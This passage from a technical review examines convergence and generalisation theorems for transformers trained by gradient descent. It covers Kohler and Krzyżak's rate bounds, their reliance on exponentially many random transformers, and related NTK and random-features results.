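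The multiplication also affects training. If the head passed on the selected value alone, a small change in the queries or keys would usually not change the output, so gradient descent could not update Q and K. Multiplying by the score gives these matrices a nonzero gradient, but that gradient contains information only about the selected token. The third token in the earlier example had scores 1, 0.5 and 1, a tie between tokens 1 and 3. Its output is 2 if token 1 is selected and 0 if token 3 is selected, and an arbitrarily small change in the weights can determine which. The gradient on either side of the tie does not reflect this jump. Softmax attention has no such jumps, and every token contributes to its gradient.

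### Random start, pruning and descent

The algorithm draws the starting weights inside the transformers from a uniform distribution on an interval whose width grows as a power of n. Practitioners instead start with small weights, usually well below 1. The proof uses a wide interval because a transformer that approximates the target well may need large weights, and some of the random transformers should start near such a solution.

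A pruning step then sets many of the weights to zero, with a separate random choice of weights for each transformer. This avoids the search for the best weights to keep that Gurevych and colleagues' classifier requires.

Projected gradient descent on the logistic loss then updates the coefficients and the weights inside the transformers. The projection replaces forbidden coefficients such as (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) by (0.6, 0.4, 0). The algorithm takes

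t_n = n · K_n

steps, each of size 1/t_n. Of all the weight settings that it passes through, it keeps the one with the lowest training loss.

The number of steps follows from a standard bound for convex functions. Suppose for the moment that only the coefficients move, so that the training loss is convex in them. Let w₀ be the starting coefficients, w* those of a reference average, and G the largest length of the gradient. With steps of size η, the best of t iterates satisfies

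L̂(best) − L̂(w*) ≤ ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(2ηt) + ηG²/2.

The gradient has K_n components, none larger than β, so G² is at most K_n β². With η = 1/(nK_n), the second term is at most β²/(2n), or about 0.004 in the example with n = 10,000. Fewer and larger steps would make this term bigger. Since ηt = 1, the first term is half the squared distance from the start to the reference. It is small only if good coefficients lie close to the starting ones, which a large K_n ensures.

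The algorithm requires a lot of computation even for small problems. Each step evaluates K_n transformers on n examples, and the whole run takes n²K_n² evaluations. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 transformers, that is 10¹² evaluations, and the theorem requires a far larger K_n.

### The theorem

Kohler and Krzyżak assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that all input numbers lie in a bounded interval. The posterior probability m must satisfy a hierarchical composition model of finite level, with every smoothness p at least 1. If the transformers have a suitable design and K_n is large enough, then for large n

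excess error ≤ c · (log n)³ · max n^(−min{p/(2(2p+K)), 1/6}),

where the maximum is over the pairs (p, K) in 𝒫 and c does not depend on n. This is part a of the theorem. It concerns classification and bounds the error on new data, not just the training loss. The number D of inputs does not appear in the exponent, though c may depend on it.

Because of the maximum, the hardest function in the composition sets the rate. If m combines functions with (p, K) = (1, 2) and others with (3, 4), the exponents are 1/8 and 3/20, and the theorem gives 1/8. In the earlier example, which applies an S-shaped curve to a sum of four products, every component function has at most two variables and is smooth of order 2, so the exponent is 1/6, the best that part a allows.

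The bound on the logistic loss comes first in the proof. Apart from logarithms, the excess logistic loss is at most of order

n^(−min{p/(2p+K), 1/3}).

The first exponent comes from balancing approximation error against generalisation error, as in the least-squares theorem, again with M = n^(K/(2p+K)) nonzero weights. But here the approximation error is about M^(−p/K) and the generalisation error is about √(M/n), so both are about n^(−p/(2p+K)).

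The cap of 1/3, which applies once p is at least K, has no counterpart in Gurevych and colleagues' theorem. It equals p/(2p+K) for p = K = 1, the case of a function of one variable with bounded slope. This fits the target of the logistic loss. With squared loss the network only has to approximate m, but with logistic loss it has to approximate log(m/(1 − m)), which adds a function of one variable to the composition. That function is steep near 0 and 1, and making m smoother does not remove it.

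One step of the proof needs a correction for rough functions of several variables. The proof allows each transformer on the order of √n nonzero weights, but the construction needs n^(K/(2p+K)), which exceeds that limit when K > 2p. For example, it needs n^(2/3) when p = 1 and K = 4. A larger K_n repairs the argument without changing the rate.

### From logistic loss to misclassification

The square root that turns the excess logistic loss into excess error halves the exponent. The reason is visible at a single input x with posterior probability m. The lowest expected logistic loss there is

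H(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m).

Suppose that f(x) has the wrong sign. The expected loss is convex in f(x), and its minimum is on the other side of zero, so the cheapest wrong answer is an output just across zero, with a loss of log 2. The excess logistic loss at x is therefore at least log 2 − H(m), and a standard inequality gives

log 2 − H(m) ≥ 2(m − 1/2)².

The wrong sign raises the probability of error at x by |2m − 1|. The square of this increase, 4(m − 1/2)², is at most twice the excess logistic loss at x. If the sign is right, the excess error is zero, so the inequality still holds. Averaging over all inputs gives the square-root inequality with the constant √2.

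The square root makes the error bound much weaker only where the labels are close to a coin toss. At m = 0.51, a wrong sign adds 0.02 to the probability of error but may add only 0.0002 to the logistic loss, so a classifier can have a tiny excess logistic loss and still have the wrong sign on many such inputs. At m = 0.99, a wrong sign adds 0.98 to the probability of error and at least 0.64 to the logistic loss, so the two increases are of similar size.

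Gurevych and colleagues also take a square root, but their exponent is p/(2p+K), twice that of part a. They start from a better bound, with exponent 2p/(2p+K), because with squared loss both errors are about the squares of those above. Kohler and Krzyżak start from p/(2p+K), and the square root halves it. However, their theorem covers a classifier that an algorithm can in principle compute.

### The faster rate and its condition on the labels

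Part b of the theorem avoids the square root. Its exponent is min{p/(2p+K), 1/3}, twice that of part a, but it needs an additional assumption, numbered (24) in the paper. For each input, let R(x) be the odds in favour of the likelier label, so that m(x) = 0.9 and m(x) = 0.1 both give R(x) = 9. The condition is that for every n

P(R(X) > rₙ) ≥ 1 − εₙ,

where rₙ grows without limit and εₙ tends to zero. In words, almost all inputs must have nearly certain labels, and increasingly so as n grows.

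This assumption makes a simpler conversion possible. Every misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the misclassification probability is at most 1.45 times the expected logistic loss. That loss is the sum of the excess, which the theorem bounds, and the lowest attainable loss, which is close to zero if the labels are nearly certain. For instance, if rₙ = n^(1/3) and εₙ = n^(−1/3), the lowest attainable loss is at most of order n^(−1/3) log n, which is small enough for the rate in part b.

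Read literally, however, the condition rules out all label noise. The distribution of X and Y is fixed, and the condition has to hold for every n. Take any number t. As soon as rₙ exceeds t,

P(R(X) > t) ≥ P(R(X) > rₙ) ≥ 1 − εₙ.

The left side does not depend on n and the right side tends to 1, so P(R(X) > t) = 1. Since t was arbitrary, the odds are infinite with probability one, and m(X) is almost surely 0 or 1.

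If annotators mislabel 1% of film reviews at random, the odds are never better than 99 to 1. With rₙ = n^(1/3), the condition then fails once n reaches 99³ = 970,299. If 5% of labels are wrong, it fails once n reaches 19³ = 6,859. Part b therefore does not apply to any task with a constant rate of label noise, however low. The Bayes classifier makes no errors under the condition, so a classifier's excess error equals its error.

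The smoothness assumption makes the condition stronger still, because it requires a gap between the two classes. Since every p is at least 1, m changes between two inputs by at most some constant B times the distance between them. If m is 0 at one possible input and 1 at another, those inputs must be at least 1/B apart.

With such a gap, giving each new input the label of its nearest training example is much simpler and has a better rate in n. To bound the error of this method, we can divide the input space into N small cubes, each with a diameter below 1/B. If a new input's cube contains a training example, the nearest one is less than 1/B away and has the same label. An error can occur only if the cube contains no training examples, which has probability at most N/(e·n), where e ≈ 2.72. The error therefore falls at least as fast as 1/n, compared with n^(−1/3) at best in part b. N grows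 exponentially with D, so this bound is useless for long inputs, but the constant c in the theorem may also grow with D.

Under a more generous reading, the distribution can change with n. The label noise can then be positive at every sample size, as long as it falls toward zero as n grows. At n = 10⁶, for example, odds above n^(1/3) = 100 mean that at most about 1% of the labels are wrong for typical inputs. The theorem would then need a single constant c that works for every distribution in the sequence. This reading does not fit the usual situation either, because a researcher usually collects more examples from the same distribution, so the noise stays the same.

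A weaker condition would give the faster exponent and allow noise. Suppose that m(x) is never strictly between 0.1 and 0.9. A wrong sign then costs at least log 2 − H(0.9), which is about 0.37, in logistic loss and adds at least 0.8 to the probability of error. The ratio of the two increases falls as m moves further from 1/2, so

excess error ≤ 2.2 · excess logistic loss.

The bound on the logistic loss does not use condition (24), so the exponent min{p/(2p+K), 1/3} follows directly, even if one label in ten is wrong. If m only stays out of the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the factor rises to about 10, but the exponent is the same. The classes still need a gap between them, because m is continuous. Even this is a strong assumption for text, where some reviews are ambiguous. When it fails, only part a applies.

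### The rate in numbers

The table compares the exponents for several values of p and K, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column gives the factor by which the sample must grow to halve the rate in part a.

| p, K | Least squares, best fit assumed | Part a | Part b | Growth in sample to halve part a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 64 |
| 1, 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 256 |
| 1, 4 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 4,096 |
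| 2, 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 64 |
| 4, 2 | 2/5 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 64 |

In the last row, p exceeds K, so the cap applies. More smoothness does not improve the guarantee further, but the least-squares exponent keeps rising towards 1/2.

The logarithmic factor matters more than the exponent at any realistic sample size. The constant c is unknown, so the figures here use c = 1 only as an illustration. At n = 10⁶, n^(−1/6) is 0.1, which alone would mean an excess error of ten percentage points. But (log n)³ is about 2,600, which raises the bound to about 260. Excess error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative.

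The bound initially gets worse with more data. The product (log n)³ · n^(−1/6) rises until log n = 18, at about 66 million examples, where it reaches 290. It then falls, dropping below 1 only near n = 10³⁴. The bound guarantees an excess error of at most 0.1 only with about 5 × 10⁴¹ examples. For p = 1 and K = 4, where the exponent is 1/12, the bound rises until about 4 × 10¹⁵ examples and falls below 1 near n = 10⁸². A smaller constant would lower these figures, but even in the best case it would have to be below 1/260 for the bound to fall below 1 at n = 10⁶.

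Under the theorem, the excess error of a transformer classifier trained by gradient descent tends to zero at a rate whose exponent does not depend on input length. The theorem gives no usable error figure for any existing data set.

### Gradient-trained regression without the composition model

Results on regression help to judge how much the composition model contributes. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, studied a feedforward network with all weights learned by gradient descent and proved a nearly optimal rate for (p, C)-smooth functions. Kohler and colleagues describe such an estimate with an expected squared error of at most a constant times

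n^(−2p/(2p+D) + ε)

for any ε > 0. The size of the network and the number of steps grow only as powers of n.

A plug-in classifier turns this into a guarantee for classification, where the excess error has exponent p/(2p+D), up to ε. The transformer's exponent in part a is better if D is greater than 2p + 2K and the cap does not apply. For p = 1 and K = 4, both exponents are 1/12 at D = 10. At D = 100, the feedforward exponent falls to 1/102, while the transformer's is still 1/12. For very short inputs, the feedforward network has the better rate and a manageable size.

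In one of two extensions of the regression result, Kohler and colleagues replace D with d* when the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d* within the larger space. For p = 1 and d* = 4, the plug-in exponent is then 1/6 regardless of D, which is better than the transformer's 1/12 for K = 4. However, this extension restricts which inputs occur, while the transformer result restricts how the label depends on the inputs, and a task may satisfy either assumption without the other.

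They also allow the training examples to be dependent, provided that the dependence between past examples and one s places later falls exponentially in s. Successive reviews by the same critic might satisfy this if the critic's mood on one day has little influence on reviews written much later. The new case to be predicted must still be independent of the training sample. Kohler and Krzyżak's theorem for transformers has no such extension.

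Kohler and colleagues write that, even with independent data, nobody knows whether networks trained by gradient descent can avoid the curse of dimensionality for hierarchical composition models unless the size of the network or the number of steps grows exponentially with n.

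## Why that proof works without learned features

Kohler and Krzyżak derive their rate from Theorem 2 in their paper, a more general result that covers any deep network architecture, with or without attention. K_n copies of the network start at independent random weights, their coefficients start at zero, and projected gradient descent updates both the weights and the coefficients. In the proof, however, gradient descent only has to pick out the copies that happened to start with useful weights.

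### A bound for any deep network

The proof first specifies a set of good weights, with which the network approximates the target well before any training. At least N_n of the K_n copies should start with good weights. For some constant c, the theorem then gives

excess logistic loss ≤ c · [ (log n)/n + R + (C_n + 1)/√N_n + G_n²/t_n + A ].

Here A is the approximation error, measured by the largest excess logistic loss among networks with good weights. R is the Rademacher complexity of a single truncated network and controls the generalisation error. The terms with C_n and G_n bound the optimisation error. C_n limits how fast a network's output changes as its weights move away from good ones, and G_n limits the norm of the gradient with respect to the coefficients. The term (log n)/n accounts for the chance of an unlucky initialisation.

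Let ρ be the probability that one random copy is good, and divide the copies into N_n groups of I_n each. A start is unlucky if at least one group has no good copy. A given group has none with probability (1 − ρ)^(I_n), so the probability of an unlucky start is at most N_n(1 − ρ)^(I_n), which the theorem requires to be at most 1/n. Truncation keeps the trained classifier's loss at order log n even after an unlucky start, so such starts add at most order (log n)/n to the expected loss. For n = 10,000, (log n)/n is about 0.0009.

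If the start succeeds, the reference is the plain average of N_n good copies. The logistic loss is convex, so the loss of the average is at most the average of the copies' losses. The copies' starting weights do not depend on the data, so their expected training loss equals their expected loss on new data, which exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most A.

### Descent on the coefficients

Gradient descent has to match the training loss of this reference. Write wₜ for the coefficients after t steps, vₜ for all the weights inside the copies, and w* for the reference coefficients. With vₜ fixed, the training loss is convex in the coefficients, so a step of size η satisfies

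L̂(wₜ, vₜ) − L̂(w*, vₜ) ≤ (‖wₜ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖²)/(2η) + ηG_n²/2.

When we add these inequalities over all steps, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last. The average gap then obeys the earlier bound for convex functions, which for t_n steps of size 1/t_n is

‖w*‖²/2 + G_n²/(2t_n).

The reference has a coefficient of 1/N_n on each of the N_n good copies, so ‖w*‖² = 1/N_n. It is therefore closer to the all-zero start when there are more good copies. The gradient term is β²/(2n), as calculated earlier.

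The reference itself changes during training, because the weights inside the good copies move. The projection limits this movement. It keeps the inner weights of all K_n copies, taken together as one long vector, within a fixed distance r of their start. If the good copies move by distances δ₁, δ₂, …, the squares of these distances add up to at most r², and the output of the average changes by at most

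C_n · (δ₁ + δ₂ + …)/N_n ≤ C_n · r/√N_n.

For example, let r = 1 and N_n = 10,000. In the worst case, every good copy moves by 0.01 and the average changes by at most 0.01 · C_n. If one copy moves by 1 and the others do not move, the average changes by at most 0.0001 · C_n. For networks with smooth activation functions, a suitable step size keeps the weights close to their start without a projection. Kohler and Krzyżak's transformers do not have smooth activations, so a projection is used to keep the weights within the limit.

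This argument does not depend on the direction in which the inner weights move. The lemma behind it holds for any sequence v₁, v₂, … within the permitted distance, so the bound would hold even if the inner weights moved at random or in a direction that increased the training loss.

The generalisation term also does not depend on which weights training reaches, because Kohler and Krzyżak compute R over all weights that training could reach from any start. They compare the training sample with an imaginary second sample and exchange examples between the two at random, which produces the random signs in the Rademacher complexity. The slope of the logistic loss lies between −1 and 0, so applying the loss to the outputs does not increase the complexity. The constraint on the coefficients then reduces the complexity of the average to that of one network.

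Neither R nor A depends on N_n or t_n, so adding copies and steps can make the optimisation terms arbitrarily small, though this takes more computation. The remaining error is that of a single transformer, and it determines the rate.

### What a good transformer does

Each good transformer has to approximate the whole target by itself. Kohler and Krzyżak write down explicit weights that do this with splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials. Every spline is a sum of products of simple factors such as x or max(x − u, 0), and in each block a head multiplies one more factor into its product. They then prove that the approximation remains accurate when all the weights have small errors at once. A transformer counts as good if every weight is within a small distance, a negative power of n, of its explicit value.

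In each head of these transformers, token 1 attends to one chosen position and all other tokens attend to another, whatever the input. Large entries in the query and key matrices, combined with the position code, outweigh the effect of the tokens' content on the attention scores. Attention thus provides fixed connections for multiplication and does not search for a relevant word that may appear anywhere in the text.

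The fixed positions also keep C_n finite. Hard-maximum attention makes the output jump when two scores tie, and no finite C_n exists near a jump. Near the good weights, the highest score leads by a wide margin, so there are no ties and C_n is at most a power of n. It is then enough for the number of good copies, N_n, to be a power of n too.

### Why the number of transformers explodes

The good copies are few, but the random start must contain a huge number of copies to include them. Since (1 − ρ)^I is at most exp(−ρI), the condition on unlucky starts holds if each group has

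I_n = log(nN_n)/ρ

copies. On average, 1/ρ draws yield one good copy, and the logarithm provides the near-certainty that no group goes without.

Suppose a network has ten weights, and each has a one in a hundred chance of starting close enough to its target value. Then ρ = 10⁻²⁰. For n = 100 and N_n = 100, log(nN_n) is 9.2, so the start needs about 9 × 10²⁰ draws for each good copy. With twenty weights, ρ falls to 10⁻⁴⁰ and the draws rise to about 9 × 10⁴⁰.

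In the transformer, each weight comes from an interval whose width is a power of n and must land in a window whose width is a negative power of n. The pruning step must also keep the right weights. Together, these requirements cost a factor of n^(−a) per weight, for some constant a, so a network with M nonzero weights is good with probability about

ρ ≈ n^(−aM) = exp(−aM log n).

A better approximation requires more weights, so M grows with the sample and ρ shrinks exponentially in M. Kohler and Krzyżak allow M to be of order √n and show that ρ is at least exp(−(log n)²√n) for large n. Their theorem requires K_n to grow faster than

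exp((log n)³√n),

which is somewhat more than the proof needs. At n = 100 this expression is about 10⁴²⁴. The condition concerns only the growth of K_n as n increases, so it does not fix a number for any particular sample, but it shows the scale.

Making the target smoother does not reduce the number to a power of n. The last part of each transformer turns an estimate of m into an estimate of log(m/(1 − m)). This part has on the order of n^(1/3) units however smooth m is, and all the weights of those units must also start near the right values.

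Kohler and Krzyżak remark that many modern applications of deep learning also use massive over-parametrisation. The comparison is weak, because a practical network may have many more weights than examples but not exponentially many, and no computer could store 10⁴²⁴ transformers.

### Representation guessing

The proof allows any movement of the inner weights, including none, so the theorem still holds if gradient descent updates only the coefficients. In Remark 3, Kohler and Krzyżak conclude that their method is "representation guessing and not representation learning". Freezing the inner weights slightly improves the bound, since the term for their movement disappears and no other term grows.

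Gradient descent does update every matrix that survives pruning, but the updates are tiny for almost all copies. The limit r applies to all K_n copies together, so the root-mean-square movement of a copy is at most r/√K_n. With 10⁴²⁴ copies and r = 1, that is 10⁻²¹². Double-precision numbers near 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a computer would store most of the weights unchanged. A few copies could still move noticeably, but the first step changes none of the weights inside the copies, because the gradient for those weights is proportional to the copy's coefficient, which starts at zero.

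The same reasoning shows that even training the coefficients is unnecessary for the rate. Suppose a learner draws the K_n random transformers, computes the training loss of each, and keeps the single best one. If at least one is good, the winner's training loss is no higher than that of the good one. The generalisation bound for a single transformer applies to the winner as well, so its excess logistic loss is at most a constant times

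(log n)/n + R + A.

This is the bound of Theorem 2 without the optimisation terms. Random search needs only one good copy and nK_n evaluations of a transformer, while the gradient method needs n²K_n². The theorem therefore doesn't show that gradient descent is better than random search. It also doesn't show that training the attention weights is useless in practice, since training could have a benefit that the upper bound doesn't include.

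Kohler and Krzyżak defend their result by comparing it with the alternatives. Unlike Gurevych and colleagues, they include the optimisation error. Other work on gradient descent relies on the neural tangent kernel. Kohler and Krzyżak cite Nitanda and Suzuki, who used it to bound the total error of a network with one hidden layer. That analysis defines the smoothness of the target through a norm that involves the kernel, whereas the transformer theorem defines it through derivatives. Kohler adds that Nitanda and Suzuki only require the number of units to be sufficiently large, which may mean exponential in n.

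The theorem covers all three errors, and its condition on derivatives is easier to interpret than one on a kernel norm. But the proof makes the optimisation error small by drawing enough transformers that good ones are present from the start, so it does not explain how training finds good weights in a network of ordinary size.

### The lower bound for random features

A method that draws the inner weights at random and trains only the output coefficients is known as learning with random features. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that it can fail on a very simple target. The target is a single ReLU neuron,

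max(0, a₁x₁ + … + a_D x_D + b),

where the D inputs have a standard Gaussian distribution and the weights are at most polynomial in D. Under minimal assumptions, random features cannot learn this function unless the number of features or the size of the coefficients grows exponentially with D. Gradient-based methods that train the neuron's own weights can learn it. Yehudai and Shamir conclude that proofs which reduce neural networks to random features are far from explaining why the networks succeed. They also give a positive result, that networks with one hidden layer can learn low-degree polynomials through random features.

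Kohler and Krzyżak reply that the practical relevance of the lower bound is unclear, because Braun and colleagues proved a useful rate for networks similar to random features. *Learning of deep convolutional network image classifiers via stochastic gradient descent* (2024) repeats this reply. Braun and colleagues' rate does not depend on the dimension, but it holds only for functions whose Fourier transform has a finite first moment. As Kohler notes, this basically requires the function to become smoother as the dimension grows. The reply therefore shows that random features work well for some classes of functions, but it does not weaken the lower bound for a single neuron.

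The lower bound matters here because the hierarchical composition model includes such neurons. Functions of two variables can add up the weighted inputs step by step, and a function of one variable then replaces a negative total with zero. The model thus contains targets that random features cannot learn efficiently in high dimension, although Kohler and Krzyżak assume bounded inputs and Yehudai and Shamir assume Gaussian ones.

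The two theorems are consistent. The lower bound allows success with exponentially many features, and K_n soon exceeds any fixed exponential in D as n grows. However, the lower bound does not explain why K_n must be exponential in √n. It concerns growth with the dimension, while the transformer theorem requires exponentially many copies even when D is small and only n increases. It requires that many because the proof relies on a single random transformer approximating the entire target.

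### Polynomial size without dimension reduction

Kohler's theorem on feedforward regression avoids this demand. It also combines many random networks in parallel, but the depth and width of each do not grow with n. Only a fixed number of weights must start near the right values, so the probability that a network is useful falls as a power of n rather than exponentially. A weighted sum of these small networks approximates the target, though no single one does, much as a spline is made up of many small pieces.

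The proof also controls overfitting differently. It shows that the weights remain bounded during training, which bounds the network's derivatives and hence the complexity of the functions it can reach. To analyse gradient descent, Kohler replaces the network at each step with its linear approximation around the current weights, for which the squared loss is convex. The reference's inner weights may therefore differ from their initial values, so gradient descent can learn the inner weights locally. Even so, Kohler remarks that the same rate holds if gradient descent trains only the output weights.

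The required network size is polynomial but still far from practical. For p = 1 and D = 2, each small network has two hidden layers with up to 32 units, and K_n must grow faster than n^4678. The number of gradient steps is of order K_n³/log n. The table shows the expressions that K_n must outgrow in the two theorems, ignoring constants. The feedforward columns are for p = 1.

| Examples n | Transformer classifier | Feedforward regression, D = 1 | Feedforward regression, D = 2 |
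|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^424 | 10^372 | 10^9,356 |
| 1,000 | 10^4,527 | 10^558 | 10^14,034 |
| 10,000 | 10^33,932 | 10^744 | 10^18,712 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^1,145,000 | 10^1,116 | 10^28,068 |

With two inputs, the polynomial requirement is the larger one until n reaches about 4,400. The exponent of n also rises steeply with D, which is consistent with Yehudai and Shamir's lower bound.

Kohler and Krzyżak (2025), in *Statistically guided deep learning*, acknowledge that the estimate in Kohler's theorem is impractical to compute because K_n and t_n are too large. They propose a version that uses the data to choose the step size and number of steps. The choice must keep the gradients small on average, make the final training loss nearly as low as the average over the run, and keep the squared distance from the starting weights at order (log n)/n. Their error bound has one term for complexity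 and another for the error of the best approximation by any network within distance 1/n of the random starting weights, so those weights must still supply the useful features. On simulated regression data with one input variable, their method ran in a reasonable time and outperformed standard estimates, including other neural networks.

Neither feedforward result solves the open problem of dimension reduction under the composition model, and the construction suggests why it is difficult. Suppose the target is g(f₁(x), f₂(x)). Some small random networks may help to approximate f₁ and others f₂, but a weighted sum of their outputs gives only a weighted sum of f₁ and f₂, without feeding the two results into g. Each random network could instead contain the entire composition, as in the transformer proof, but then many weights must be right at the same time. Alternatively, gradient descent could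 build f₁ and f₂ inside the network, but the proofs so far do not show that it does.

Kohler and colleagues conclude, as a by-product of this line of work, that learning the inner weights "is not important". This holds for the rates proved so far, but it leaves open whether learned inner weights could replace the exponential number of random ones. For transformers trained by gradient descent, they still cite the 2023 version of Kohler and Krzyżak's theorem, and there appears to be no later version with a polynomial number of transformers.

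## Convergence when the weights stay near their random start

Kohler and Krzyżak's theorem needs exponentially many transformers because a single random copy has to approximate the whole target. Other proofs combine the effects of small weight changes across the whole network, so they need far fewer heads or hidden units. But they require the weights to stay close to their random starting values.

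### The neural tangent kernel

Close to its starting weights θ₀, a network is almost linear in its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩,

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. Take the small model f = u·v·x again, with x = 1 and the start u = v = 1. The gradient is (1, 1), so the approximation is 1 + (u − 1) + (v − 1). At u = v = 1.1 it gives 1.20, and the true output is 1.21. At u = v = 2 it gives 3, and the true output is 4.

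The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two such gradients:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩.

If it is large, a small step that raises the output at x also raises it at x′. Collect the outputs on the n training inputs in a vector f and the labels in a vector y, and let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values. Under gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors, the outputs obey

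df/dt = −K(f − y).

If K stays constant, this is a linear equation with an exact solution. Suppose there are two training inputs, and each has kernel value 2 with itself and 1 with the other. K then has eigenvalues 3 and 1. An error common to both inputs shrinks like exp(−3t), while a difference between their errors shrinks like exp(−t). At t = 2, about 0.2% of the common error and 14% of the difference remain. If two inputs have identical gradients, one eigenvalue is zero, and the linearised network never learns to give them different labels.

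The linear approximation becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of H heads and divides by √H, and training shifts each head's weights by about 1/√H. To first order, each head's output changes by about 1/√H, so the network's output can change by H · (1/√H)/√H = 1. The second-order change per head is about 1/H, which adds up to only H · (1/H)/√H = 1/√H. With 10,000 heads, each head's weights move by about 0.01, the network's output can change by 1, and the linear approximation is off by about 0.01. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) proves an error bound of order 1/√H for heads with softmax attention.

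### Two ways to scale the attention scores

Multiplying the scores by 1/width instead of the usual 1/√width turns attention into a plain average in a very wide network. If the starting entries of Q and K have variance 1, each entry of QᵀK is a sum of random products, and the number of products equals the width. At width 10,000, the typical size of an entry is 100. Multiplying by 1/√width reduces it to 1, while multiplying by 1/width reduces it to 0.01.

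Wu and colleagues calculate the limiting NTK of their encoder under the factor 1/width and find that, because of plain averaging, the kernel depends on each input only through the average of its tokens. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, even with a position code on each token, so the kernel does not distinguish them. The gradients for the query and key matrices also contribute nothing to the kernel. An analysis in this limit therefore covers a network without working attention.

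Wu and colleagues compared the two factors on handwritten digits, using a one-layer, single-head image transformer. At width 16 the training curves were similar. At width 1,024 training was slower with 1/width than with the other factor, and at width 16,384 training with 1/width was extremely slow.

### Fitting every training label

The main theorem of Wu and colleagues uses the factor 1/√width. Their encoder has one softmax attention layer, a ReLU layer, average pooling and a linear output, and gradient descent updates all the weights on the squared loss. Just before the output step, the network has turned each training input into a list of hidden features. Stack these lists as the rows of a matrix F, and let α be the smallest singular value of F at the start. If α is large enough compared with the starting loss and the norms of the starting weights, then after t steps of size η

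L̂(θₜ) ≤ (1 − ηα²/2)^t · L̂(θ₀).

For example, if ηα²/2 is 0.01, then 1,000 steps reduce the loss to less than 0.005% of its starting value.

This is because the gradient for the output weights is Fᵀ(f − y), and its length is at least the smallest singular value of F times the length of f − y. So the gradient cannot vanish while any training error remains, provided F keeps its full rank. The rest of the proof shows that the other weights move too little to push the singular value below α/2. Strictly, this gives α²/4 in the formula instead of α²/2, which only halves the guaranteed speed.

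The width must be at least n for α to be positive, but with the starting variances common in practice, the proof requires a width of order n³, ignoring logarithms. The abstract gives n² as sufficient, and Arda and colleagues repeat that figure, but it applies only with the factor 1/width. If the starting values are also chosen for NTK analysis, order n is enough. For 1,000 examples, these widths are a billion, a million and a thousand, before constants. The requirement is smaller with 1/width because the attention layer has turned into an average, so Wu and colleagues do not conclude that 1/width is better.

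The inputs must be bounded, the tokens of each input must be linearly independent, and different inputs must rarely be similar. Wu and colleagues measure similarity by the inner product of the matrices XᵀX of two inputs and assume that it exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t^c), for some c > 0. In a sample of 100 film reviews, they found that this probability decays roughly exponentially.

Arda and colleagues object that the proof only works if the token dimension d is at least the number of training examples n, and they are right. One lemma takes the attention output at the first token of each training input, which gives n vectors with d entries each, and requires the n × n matrix of their inner products to be positive definite. That matrix has rank at most d, so with d = 768 and 10,000 examples, some of its eigenvalues are always zero and the lemma never applies. The flaw may be repairable,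 because the matrix that matters is the corresponding one after the ReLU, which can have full rank even when d is small. But its smallest eigenvalue might then shrink as n grows, which would increase the required width.

The probability in the theorem is a more serious problem. The similarity condition rules out large similarities, whereas the lemma needs every similarity to be at most of order 1/n². For thresholds that small, exp(−t^c) is close to 1. With l tokens per input, the lemma holds with probability at least

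1 − exp(−C · (n − 1)^(−c)/l)

for some constant C. Taking C = 1, c = 1/2, n = 1,001 and l = 100 gives a probability of 0.03%. Even as c tends to zero, it only rises to 1%. More data make the guarantee less likely to apply.

The token dimension can affect whether training converges in practice. Wu and colleagues fed vectors of 100 numbers to the network, either as one token of dimension 100 or as 100 tokens of dimension 1. Training converged in the first format and failed in the second. With tokens of dimension 1, every hidden feature is a combination of the same two patterns, one for positive and one for negative attention outputs, so F has rank at most 2.

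Convergence of this kind does not show how well a network will perform on new data. The theorem allows arbitrary bounded labels, and in one experiment Wu and colleagues drew the labels at random, independently of the inputs. The sufficiently wide networks fitted these labels too.

### Training only the values, or only the queries

The query and key matrices may not need training if other weights can fit the data. Song, Han and colleagues (2024) show this in *Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers* for a single multi-head attention layer with fixed output weights. The network predicts a number for every token, again under squared loss. When the query and key matrices are fixed, the attention weights are fixed too, so the prediction is linear in the value matrices and the loss is convex. If the attention outputs of all heads, placed side by side, form a matrix of full rank,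 gradient descent on the value matrices alone drives the training loss to zero at a geometric rate.

Full rank requires H · d ≥ n · l, meaning at least as many attention outputs per token as there are labels to fit. For 1,000 reviews of 100 tokens and d = 64, the condition requires at least 1,563 heads. Song and colleagues acknowledge a gap between this condition and practice. Their tests on film reviews used two heads and d = 64, so H · d was 128.

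The same geometric convergence holds when gradient descent updates the query, key and value matrices together, but the initialization must satisfy a stricter condition. Either the initial predictions must be close to the labels, or the fixed output weights must be large and the initial value matrices small. Training the queries and keys does not improve the guaranteed rate.

Song and colleagues then train only the query matrices. They compare softmax with Gaussian attention, where the weight between two tokens is the exponential of minus their scaled squared distance. These weights need not sum to one. With enough parameters and a suitable start, Gaussian attention reaches zero training loss. For softmax, they prove only that the gradient tends to zero. They also construct a softmax example in which the gradient is zero from the start while the loss is still above zero.

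In this case, each of the two tokens contributes 3 after the value and output steps. Softmax attention averages these contributions, so the prediction is 3 whatever the queries are. If the label is 5, the error never changes. Song and colleagues present this as a suboptimal point where gradient descent gets stuck. However, no other query matrix would do better, so the example shows a limit on what softmax attention can represent with fixed values, not a failure to find a good solution. Gaussian attention avoids this limit because its weights need not sum to one. Training the values would also remove the problem.

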